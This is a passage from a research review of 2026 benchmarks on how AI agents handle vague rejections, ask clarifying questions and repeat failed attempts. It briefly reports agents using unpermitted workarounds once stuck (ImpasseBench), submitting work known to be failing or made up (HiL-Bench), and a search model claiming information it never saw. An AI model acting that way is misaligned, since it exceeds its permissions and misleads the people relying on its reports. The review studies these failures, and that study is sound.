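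Grok had less success with a spring-latch door lock. It measured clearances and revised the hinges, handle bearings, cam, latch and strike plate, but it couldn't tell from the failures which of these mattered, and the lock never passed. In a separate run with full feedback, Grok learned that the latch passed 13 of 15 checks and failed to catch after each closing. It reshaped the latch and cleared a remaining collision between two parts, and the lock passed.

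Grok used up its budget in 36 of the 46 pass-or-fail runs. Astra handed in partial results in 43, typically with about 138 of its 180 minutes left, so its score of zero includes many designs that it never finished testing. It repeatedly explained that it lacked the evidence for a targeted revision. Asking for that evidence would be the natural next step, but the agents had no way to request the hidden measurements, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Astra would have asked for them.

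Seeing the details of a test may matter more than having an official verdict. In another condition, the agents had a simulator and could read its full output, but had to devise their own tests. Astra then produced eight working mechanisms and Grok ten.

*LEAF* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for agents that control robots. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra retried tasks they had failed, with four levels of feedback, starting with the bare outcome. The main obstacle was working out why they had failed. Capable agents could plan the recovery themselves when told only the physical cause.

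### Submitting in order to get a hint

If the evaluator gives a hint after each failure, resubmitting is itself a way of asking for help. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of team, each with three copies of the same model. In one, the copies acted as planner, executor and reviewer, and the reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In the other, all three had the same general prompt, and the third copy decided. An evaluator that knew the solution returned a verdict and, after a failure, a hint. Each team had up to six rounds.

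Using gemma-4-31B on 1,600 competition mathematics problems, teams with and without roles were equally accurate on their first submitted answers. The teams with roles submitted 1.27 times per problem on average and eventually solved 22% of the problems they first got wrong. The teams without roles submitted 3.20 times and solved 61%. Reviewers on the teams with roles often held answers back, which also kept their teams from getting hints. When Yang and colleagues overrode the reviewer on 400 problems and submitted an answer in every round, without changing the role prompts, the share of initially failed problems that the team went on to solve rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

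More submissions help only if they bring information. In another condition, teams without roles submitted in almost every round but saw neither the verdict nor the hint. They stuck with a single answer in 84.5% of their failed runs and recovered from only 5% of wrong first answers. Because these teams lacked both, the result can't show how much the hint alone helped.

These submissions also took up no one's time, because the evaluator was a model. Yang and colleagues limited the number of rounds but did not penalize failed submissions. A human reviewer might give the same hint in reply to a direct question, without having to check another wrong answer. A count of wasted retries should therefore consider what the evaluator sends back. A third submission may be a good decision if it gets a new hint, but another bare "no" rules out only one guess.

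### What an unasked question costs

The researchers in these experiments decided in advance which agents would get informative feedback, and no agent could ask for it. The difference in results between informative and bare feedback therefore estimates what an agent loses by not asking, assuming it would have asked the right question and received an equally good answer.

In the OSWorld experiment, the gap is 8.5 points for GPT-5, 4.2 for Claude and 10.4 for Kimi, but the simulated user had to respond to every failure to produce it. GPT-5 fails about 42 of every 100 tasks on its first attempt, so the simulated user gave at least that many answers for 8.5 additional successes, or about five answers for each. The figure is also about five for Kimi and seven for Claude. These are minimums, because a task that failed again drew another answer. Leaving aside any retries saved, asking after every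 failure is worthwhile only if each additional success is worth more than five to seven answers. An agent that asked only when it couldn't find the fault itself would need fewer answers per additional success.

The gap is larger when the evaluator can give specific facts. On HumanEval Pro, showing the failed tests raised Sonnet's score by 36 points more than a bare rejection did, and Gemini's by 56 points more. The details came from a test script, which can print them after every failure without the agent asking, so the designer of the loop could close this gap more easily than the agent could.

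In practice, answers would often be less helpful than the ones in these experiments. For example, someone who wants the screen to stay bright is unlikely to know which system setting a script will check. But an agent can also ask before its first attempt. Clarifying the OSWorld tasks in advance gave GPT-5 about two thirds of the improvement it got from retries with targeted feedback. For Kimi, the share was only about a fifth.

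## Whether agents ask when they lack information

A newer group of benchmarks lets the agent decide whether to ask someone who knows the missing facts, usually a simulated user who is available throughout. Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent notices that its task is underspecified, meaning the description omits information needed to complete it correctly. An agent facing a vague rejection needs that skill too, although it may ask more or less often than it does in these tests.

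### How HiL-Bench works

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 coding and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and created three to five information gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

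An agent can't fill the gaps in HiL-Bench by searching or guessing, so asking is clearly the better choice. Annotators rejected any gap whose answer appeared in the agent's files, or that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. The team kept a task only if models almost always failed it without help and at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given all the information. The separator in the export button example might not have qualified, because an agent could try the few common separators one by one.

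The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model to compare the question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap on the list, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one. The tool also wrongly rejects about 9% of valid questions.

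Reading the task description reveals few of the gaps. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description and the ask_human tool.

HiL-Bench has no rejection loop. The agent works, asks whatever it likes along the way and submits, and no critic sends the work back.

Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of the gaps that its questions uncover:

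Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks three questions, two of which each uncover one gap. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and Ask-F1 is 0.57. Asking about everything lowers the score. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent uncovers four of five gaps with 50 questions and scores 0.145.

In the four-gap example, one more question raises the score to 0.75 if it uncovers another gap and lowers it to 0.50 if it doesn't. Asking therefore improves the expected score if the chance of uncovering a gap is above 29%, which is half the current score. This threshold is the same however busy the person is, because Ask-F1 measures how well an agent's questions uncover gaps, not whether they were worth someone's time.

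### How much agents lose by not asking

The table gives percentage scores for four models. A task counts as passed if at least one of three independent attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
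| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The database tasks each leave out about four pieces of information. On average, GPT-5.3 Codex asked one question per task, Claude asked 4.5, and Gemini asked 6.6.

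The shortage of questions is less severe than the pass rates suggest, because an agent can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent uncovers each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it uncovers all four in 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, which is close to Claude's 39.3%.

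Later models did better, at least on code. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the coding tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall on those tasks rose from 27% to 55%. GPT-5.4 could pass 67% of them with full information, so better asking probably explains much of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% of the coding tasks with the same recall as Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models.

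*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those newer models on 100 software projects based on commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agent receives an incomplete request and interviews a simulated client before it writes any code. Its instructions tell it to ask about missing details, and there is no limit on the number of questions. Even so, when the nine models ended their interviews, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

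Those interviews still greatly increased completion rates. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without a client, 49% after an interview, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra had the best result after an interview, at 67%.

The agents seldom misunderstood what the client told them. In a test after the interview, they answered questions about the requirements. For requirements the client had fully disclosed, 3% to 6% of their answers were wrong and another 2% to 15% were incomplete. The agents missed much more information because they stopped asking too early.

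### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed agent runs on HiL-Bench by cause of failure. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs, and giving them the ask_human tool changed little. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed a measure of stable economic conditions. According to the notes supplied with the task, the database had no `economic_resilience` column, but GPT-5.4 used that column anyway. Gemini often explored a database without ever running the decisive query. With ask_human available, it usually ran the query but got it wrong.

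Claude was better at noticing when it lacked information. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of the failed database runs where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made up information, it recognized that it was stuck and submitted anyway.

The 45% amounts to nine runs out of 20, and Claude had no one to ask in those runs, so the figure isn't evidence that it knew it should ask and didn't. With ask_human available, Claude submitted despite evidence of failure in eight runs out of 20. The other models did so in 29% to 35% of the same class of failures, so Claude was not much different from them. However, it was the only model to state outright that a task was impossible.

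The closest thing to a rejection in HiL-Bench is a prompt to reconsider, which the harness sends after an agent submits code. GPT-5.3 Codex sometimes resubmitted immediately in response, several times in a row. Trinh and colleagues noticed this while reading transcripts and did not measure how often it happened.

A vague rejection would probably do more to prompt a question from an agent that overlooked a gap than from one that knew it was stuck when it submitted. The first agent learns that something is wrong and might then ask, but the second learns almost nothing new from "does not meet requirements", so it has little more reason to ask than before.

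Agents also pass up information they could get without taking up anyone's time. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents edit photographs and other images to match a target image. In one version, the agent knew which tools to use but not how strongly to apply them. It could render its edit up to four times, look at the result after each render and adjust the settings.

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after the first render in 99.8% of these tasks and GPT-6.1 in all of them, although most results were too far from the target to pass. When the agents had to use all four renders, Claude's pass rate rose from 13% to 30% and GPT-6.1's from 19% to 50%. Twelve weaker models improved from just 5.6% to 8.2% on average, so extra renders help only agents that can work out what to change.

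No person was involved, so reluctance to interrupt people can't explain why the agents stopped. They may have judged the work good enough. If agents in HiL-Bench ask too little for the same reason, a rejection could help by showing them that the work isn't finished.

### Asking about the right things

An agent may ask many questions and still miss the facts that matter. Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark with an operator who knows the hidden facts, tests for this by matching relevant facts with irrelevant ones, which Tang and colleagues call twins. In the routing task, for example, vehicle 1's 10:00 deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't, because the best plan already meets it. An agent that asks without thinking about its plan should uncover relevant facts and twins at about the same rate.

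To separate poor asking from poor planning, the team also gave each model all the hidden facts at the start. They scored each plan's loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that is impossible to carry out or at least as bad as one that is. The asking gap is the loss of the agent's initial plan minus the loss of the plan it made with all the facts. The table shows averages over the 43 tasks, using the simulated operator that imitates the human participants.

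| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts | Loss of initial plan | Asking gap | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 2% | 0% |

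Every model lost more from missing facts than from planning errors. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's initial plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. DeepSeek has the smallest asking gap partly because it planned badly even when it had all the facts, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

The three models that asked regularly had only a weak preference for relevant facts, and this preference disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, but they covered only 24% of the relevant facts and 21% of the twins. These tasks involve many flights, ships or clients, and an agent can't ask about them all because the operator answers only questions about specific objects and sends at most 15 messages. The agent would have to work out which facts could change its plan, for example by solving the problem with several possible values and checking which ones change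 the answer.

Some models ask more than they need to. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from tasks in three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software. Trial runs showed that agents could reliably work out the missing information themselves in 70 of these tasks. A simulated user answered agents' questions, and their prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information. Agents would probably ask less without that hint.

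Each table cell shows the share of runs in which the model asked a question, then the percentage-point change in its pass rate when it could ask.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +7 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +6 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +5 | 12%, +4 |
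| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4 | 0%, −1 |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same improvement. It asked in all but 3% of runs, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the runs where agents could work out the information themselves. The same readiness to ask helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% while the other models hardly asked and hardly improved. An agent that seems to ask too much on one kind of task may ask about the right amount on another.

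Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the questions. In 41% of the runs with questions, some were aimed at the wrong thing, such as a detail the agent could have found by itself. This share ranged from 35% to 47% depending on the agent's model, and it was 58% among runs that failed the task. The most common fault was combining several questions in one message. Counting this as a fault is questionable, since a person may prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

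Agents can adjust how much they ask. Over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user ready to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Asking increased how much of each task it completed by 25.6 percentage points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. With the executive, the agent therefore asked less than half as many questions but kept about two thirds of the benefit.

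### Asking before the work or during it

Claude's results on the HiL-Bench database tasks show that an agent may have to explore before it knows what to ask. Exploring is different from starting the work before asking. Li and colleagues compared their usual setup, in which the agent asks all its questions before coding, with one in which it could alternate between coding and asking. In both, the agent could inspect the project's files before its first question.

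Letting the models ask at any time, rather than requiring them to ask before coding, made the results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of the projects when it could ask during coding and 49% when it had to ask beforehand. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 13% and 39%. Both models also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted, so their code was not the only problem.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Another possible reason is that agents put off questions when they can ask them later, and then never do. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it used two of the cheapest models in the study.

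Either explanation would be a problem for an agent that asks its first question after a rejection. It has already built its work on a wrong assumption, and the answer may require it to undo more than the part it asked about. But no critic rejected work during coding in this experiment, and a rejection might make an agent more willing to drop its assumptions.

### When a rejection replaces a question

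Among these benchmarks, only Ask2Decide has an evaluator that rejects work and then lets the agent try again. Its results show that agents can recover from rejections without having asked good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 for the initial plan to 0.62 after at most two revisions. The other three models' average losses fell from 0.60–0.82 to 0.42–0.45.

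Tang and colleagues judge asking only by an agent's initial plan, because a rejection often reveals which part of the plan is wrong. About half of their simulated operator's replies to wrong plans include the missing fact. The final plans of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, were about equally good, even though GPT-6.1 Sol had found out more beforehand.

Most of this recovery happened on small problems. The three models that regularly asked questions finished the easy and medium tasks with average losses of 0.13 or less, but all four models finished the 17 larger tasks with average losses between 0.77 and 0.82. The final loss also doesn't include the operator's time.

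The question counts leave it unclear how often agents asked after a rejection. Tang and colleagues define the count as questions before the initial plan, but their tables label it as questions per episode, which would include the revisions. If the tables are right, GLM-5.3 Flash is a clear example of resubmitting instead of asking. Its initial plan was unusable in 98% of the tasks, yet it asked less than one question per task over the whole episode. If the count stops at the initial plan, GLM-5.3 Flash may have asked many questions after its rejections.

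## What agents do after repeated failures

Suppose a reviewer has rejected three patches to the export button without giving a reason. If the agent sends its last patch again, it is repeating itself. If it changes the date format and resubmits, it is making a varied guess, which rules out one possibility. If it opens last year's exports to check their layout, it is diagnosing the fault. If it stops and reports that it can't tell what the reviewer wants, it is giving up, although a helpful reader might treat the report as a question and answer it. Counting an agent's steps before it fails doesn't distinguish between repeats, guesses and diagnosis, even though exact repeats are far more likely to be a waste.

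### Persisting after the evidence is in

*Knowing When to Stop* introduces ImpasseBench, which tests whether coding agents stop when they can't make progress alone. It takes 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and breaks the agent's working environment in one of twelve ways. Six of the faults need outside help, such as a read-only disk or a missing package that the agent can't download. Three prevent testing but still let the agent write a fix, and two go away if the agent tries again. In the last, the task describes a bug that doesn't exist. The agent can take up to 80 steps.

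For each lasting fault, the benchmark specifies what an agent must have seen to know that it is stuck. If a package is missing, for example, the agent must have seen the error that names the package and then failed to install it. A program checks every step against this rule and marks the first one at which the agent has enough evidence. In the basic version of the test, the agent can end its run at any time and state that it couldn't verify its work. It can't ask anyone for help, and no reviewer rejects what it submits.

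Agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, on average after seven or eight steps. Even so, 33.5% of these runs continued until the budget ran out. Another 51.1% ended with a statement that the work was unverified, and the other 15% or so ended early without one. The budget was large enough for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it.

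The next table compares the eight models. The last column covers only one fault, the permanent loss of the sandbox early in a run. It gives the share of calls that exactly repeated an earlier one, counting only calls made after the agent had enough evidence.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Blocked runs that used all 80 steps | Average calls after enough evidence | Exact repeats after losing the sandbox |
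|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 11.1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 10.5 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 56.2 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 59.5 | 73.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 66.0 | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 67.9 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 21.9 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 14.6 | 0.2% |

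A model's skill at fixing code doesn't predict when it stops. The two GPT models solved the largest number of ordinary tasks and the two Qwen models solved the fewest, but all four almost always ended their runs before the limit.

Claude Haiku and Kimi were about equally persistent, each making more than 70 further calls on average after losing the sandbox. Most of Kimi's calls were exact repeats, while nearly all of Haiku's were new. But the sandbox was permanently gone, so Haiku's new commands failed for the same reason as the old ones. An agent with a low rate of exact repeats can therefore be just as stuck as one that mostly repeats itself.

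Some of the later effort may have been worthwhile. By step 3 of one run with a missing package, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence to stop, and its other 77 steps included attempts to replace the package. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B completed at least 46 of 100 tasks with a missing package and no outside help, so continuing can work. But missing packages account for only 264 of the 4,344 blocked runs, so they can't explain the overall result. Some agents also tried workarounds they had no permission to use, always after they had enough evidence to stop.

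In most of these failures, the agent was told what was wrong. For example, an agent that tries to write to a read-only disk gets an error message that identifies the problem. Many agents kept trying well after a message like that, so vagueness alone can't explain why agents resubmit, and clearer rejections may not be enough to stop them. Having nobody to ask for help probably contributed, since far fewer runs hit the limit when agents had a tool for requesting human help.

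Agents may still do worse when the problem is vague. When the reported bug didn't exist, no error message pointed to the problem, so the agent had to work out that the task description was wrong. Agents reported this and left the code unchanged in only 10.7% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though it never ran out of steps on the blocked tasks. The benchmark scores this case by a different rule, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But an agent that stops in good time after a clear error may still fail to question its instructions.

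### When a search tool refuses

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested how much the wording of a failure message matters to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The researchers kept the failure the same and changed only the message. They took 557 questions and removed the passages that contained the answers. A normal search tool would then return irrelevant passages, but theirs could instead refuse every search, in one of several wordings. The agent could search up to eight times, say that it didn't know, or answer anyway, but it had nobody to ask.

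The table shows how often two of the agents admitted that they didn't know, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| What the search tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 14% | 28% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 18% | 29% |
| An empty list | 91% | 49% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 90% | 50% |
| The code and an explanation that the information may be missing | 94% | 57% |
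| The code, the explanation, and advice to try another search or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% |

A bare refusal was enough for Qwen. For Haiku, the explanation added about 8 percentage points, and the advice added another 23. An acceptable alternative seems to have helped Haiku more than a reason for the failure. If critics' rejections work the same way, adding "ask me if this is unclear" might change an agent's behaviour more than a longer explanation of the fault, though this experiment didn't give agents the option of asking questions.

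An explanation can also make an agent retry more times before it stops. On questions that require facts from more than one article, Qwen3-8B searched 1.4 times on average when it received irrelevant passages and 4.1 times when it received explained refusals. With the advice added, it searched 1.7 times.

The refusals had less effect on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 said they didn't know in only 3% of cases after an explained refusal and 6% after one with advice. They mostly answered from memory. After explained refusals, 39% of their answers were correct and 43% were wrong or hedged. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before its task, had more effect than any refusal, but it only raised the rate of "don't know" answers to 17%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, searched more after explained refusals. It gave up in less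 than 1% of cases and often claimed to have found information that it had never seen.

The results for Sonnet and Opus suggest that a model with a plausible answer of its own needs more than a failure message to make it stop. They don't mean that either model would ignore a critic, because answering from memory after a failed search is more defensible than resubmitting after a rejection. The model may well know the answer even if the search tool has no evidence, whereas a rejection means that the answer itself was unacceptable.

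### Unused chances to ask

Agents in the search experiment and in the basic version of ImpasseBench had nobody to question, but those in *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could contact the people or offices involved in a problem. Each agent acted as a personal assistant for 60 simulated days, reading records and noticing problems such as a bill that the user had already paid. Six systems each went through eight simulated lives three times, with 24 problems in each life. The share of problems handled successfully ranged from 24% for Grok 4.6 to 62% for GPT-6 Astra, which ran in a different harness from the others.

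Zhang and colleagues looked for the main cause of each of 1,936 failures. In 21.3% of them, the agent had a permitted way forward and didn't use it, or stuck with an action that wasn't working. The share was about 10% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, and 48% for Grok. This category includes agents that failed to retry or change their approach as well as those that failed to ask a question, so these figures don't show how often asking would have helped.

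In one of its failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping the owner of a food business and noticed that an inspection overlapped with a pickup. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available again, the two times were still in the agent's input, and a week remained before the deadline, but the agent never tried again.

Agents did much better when a reply told them what to fix. Sometimes an office returned a request for correction or resolved only part of the problem, and its reply named the missing field and the format for supplying it. In the five systems that shared a harness, agents had enough time for another attempt after 99 returned requests and 126 partly resolved ones. They sent an acceptable follow-up in all 225 cases, and 200 of these led to success.

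The feedback accounts for only part of the difference between these cases and the missed opportunities. Agents received this feedback only after contacting someone about the problem, so these cases probably overrepresent easier problems and more active runs. Still, the agents could reliably revise and resubmit when they knew what to change, but had more trouble deciding for themselves that it was time to ask or try again.

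A less specific rejection led Qwen3.8 Max to do neither. On day 19, a system rejected its request for a rent review because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. Qwen guessed that a record was missing, though the rejection hadn't mentioned one, and saved a note to retry when it arrived. On day 24, two days before the deadline, Qwen reported that it hadn't retried because there was still no such record. This kind of waiting is easy to mistake for patience, and an evaluation that counts only repeated submissions would miss it.

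One mistaken sentence in an agent's saved notes can also stop it from asking, even when it is able to. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone about a problem. The model made a permitted inquiry in five of 60 trials. When the note correctly distinguished asking from making a commitment, the model asked in all 60. The researchers wrote the false note themselves, so the test doesn't show how often agents create such rules.

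### How often agents repeat themselves

Published rates of repetition vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by a network of government AI institutes. Two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F, attempted cybersecurity puzzles that required finding a hidden piece of text. The testers searched the transcripts for repeated actions and nearly identical reasoning steps.

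Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks had scored as failures. They removed the runs where the agent had actually succeeded, the task was broken or the evidence was unclear, then looked for the earliest decisive cause of each of the remaining 122 failures.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), the agents answered questions by calling search and database tools. The rates in the table are for Gemini 3 Flash when it chose one step at a time.

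| Study | What counted as repetition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | The same tool with the same arguments, at least three turns in a row | 12.4% of Model F's runs, 28.9% of Model E's |
| Seah and colleagues | Two consecutive steps of reasoning with more than 75% similarity in wording | 3.6% of Model F's runs, 55.3% of Model E's |
| Dong and colleagues | Repeating an action without noticing that it changes nothing | Main cause of 29.5% of genuine failures |
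| Dong and colleagues | Repeating a plan without finding a workable alternative | Main cause of 16.4% of genuine failures |
| *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* | The same tool with the same arguments, at least twice in a task | 30% to 45% of tasks |

The figures can't be averaged or ranked because the studies count different things. Seah and colleagues counted every run in which the pattern appeared, including runs that succeeded. Dong and colleagues counted only failures whose root cause was repetition. The tool-calling study has the loosest definition, since two identical calls at different points in a task are enough. Its rate also depends on the tools, and rose to 66.9% on one set of questions when each search returned only one result.

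A purely mechanical count of repeated actions can include useful ones. In one example from Seah and colleagues, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the program was a maze or a map, the agent may have been moving forward each time. In their example of stagnant reasoning, the agent was trying to leave the loop. It announced twice in a row, in almost the same words, that it was giving up because the system no longer responded to its calls.

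Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the action had any effect. In one of their cases, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". They also distinguish an agent that has a workable plan but doesn't detect that its click failed from one that can't produce another plan. Asking a person would probably help the second agent more, because the first could find the fault by checking its screen. But this distinction requires judgement. The initial labels, produced by two models, matched only moderately on causes, and human reviewers had to settle the differences.

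A definition of repetition can also be too broad. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which agents called one tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. That figure includes varied guesses if the arguments changed between calls. Comparing the exact text is stricter, but it treats two calls as different even if the agent only adds a space. *Feedback That Backfires* therefore reports a second rate that ignores spacing and the order of named arguments. Neither comparison can recognize a patch that the agent has rewritten without changing what it does.

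### Telling diagnosis from guessing, and when agents quit

A useful diagnosis can look like another attempt. GPT-6 Astra tested its toolbox lid twice, changing only the direction of the push, and the two tests together revealed the fault. They counted as a diagnosis because the agent learned something from the difference between them and used it. An observer can't tell whether this happened from the number of calls or how much they vary.

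Agents often change their approach after a failure without doing much to diagnose it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded what agents did immediately after a tool failed. They retried the tool after 21% of failures, switched to another tool after 57%, and used some other fallback after 22%. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, no agent worked out the precise fault, such as whether it was temporary or permanent. An agent can switch tools or change a date format simply because the last attempt failed.

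*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, gives separate scores for responding to an error, adjusting the parameters, switching strategy and avoiding identical repeats. An agent could score well on avoiding identical repeats while still guessing.

An agent that gives up stops wasting effort, but it may give up too soon. In the cybersecurity tests, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs. Model E abandoned fewer than 10%, but its persistence helped little. It used its full text allowance in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder set of puzzles, and doubling the allowance hardly increased its success rate.

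One of Model F's abandoned runs resembles the situation of an agent with a vague critic. Model F submitted the same answer repeatedly, and the checker rejected it each time, with nobody available to answer a question. It tried other approaches, then concluded that the puzzle was beyond its abilities and quit. It may have been right about that puzzle, but its record gives reason for doubt. On the easier set, it solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others.

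## Why models repeat failed attempts and miss what they do not know

An agent that resubmits a rejected patch unchanged and an agent that submits a new wrong guess both waste a retry, but probably for different reasons. The first agent may be copying its earlier patch, because a language model writes each word partly by continuing patterns in the preceding text, which includes the failed patch. A new wrong guess needs another explanation, such as a wrong belief about what the reviewer wants.

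The models in this section's experiments could not ask anyone questions, so the results are evidence about why models retry badly, but only indirect evidence about why they don't ask.

### Copying from the transcript

*Feedback That Backfires* measures copying in six small models that work in a simulated office, with tools for files, contacts and calendars. In one run, a model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It converted the distance, then called the file-writing tool with a badly formed argument and got an error. It sent the identical call four more times and ran out of steps.

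The paper's main measure, corrective gain, compares how likely a model is to write the failed call before and after the failure enters the transcript:

corrective gain = log-probability of the call before the attempt − log-probability of the same call after the transcript records the attempt and its error

A positive gain means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. Harnesses keep such records to discourage repeats. The experiment gave every model the same ready-made mistakes, such as a correct call with one required argument missing. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 for tool calls, or about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely.

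Among four possible calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always written their most likely next token, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and at most 3% for the other three.

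Either the call itself or the error message could be responsible, so the experiment includes a third version of the transcript, in which the tool replies only "Call recorded." This splits the change into two parts:

effect of the call's text = log-probability after the call and the neutral reply − log-probability before the attempt

effect of the error message = log-probability after the call and the error − log-probability after the call and the neutral reply

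The two effects add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed. On tool calls, the call's text accounted for 83% of the total. The error message accounted for the rest, making the failed call slightly more likely still, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the argument again. In a second test, where the models repaired Python functions, real error messages made the failed code slightly less likely. The models responded to what those messages said, but having the failed code in the transcript typically had an effect about 60 times as large.

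Neither a longer error message that named the correct argument nor one cut down to the type of error had a measurable effect on repetition. Models were more likely to repeat a failed call when the message quoted it or when a second or third failure of the same call was on record. So in models like these, identical resubmissions don't depend on the rejection being vague.

Copying should also make the correct call more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one. It did, but the increase was much smaller than for the failed call.

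### Attempts to stop the copying

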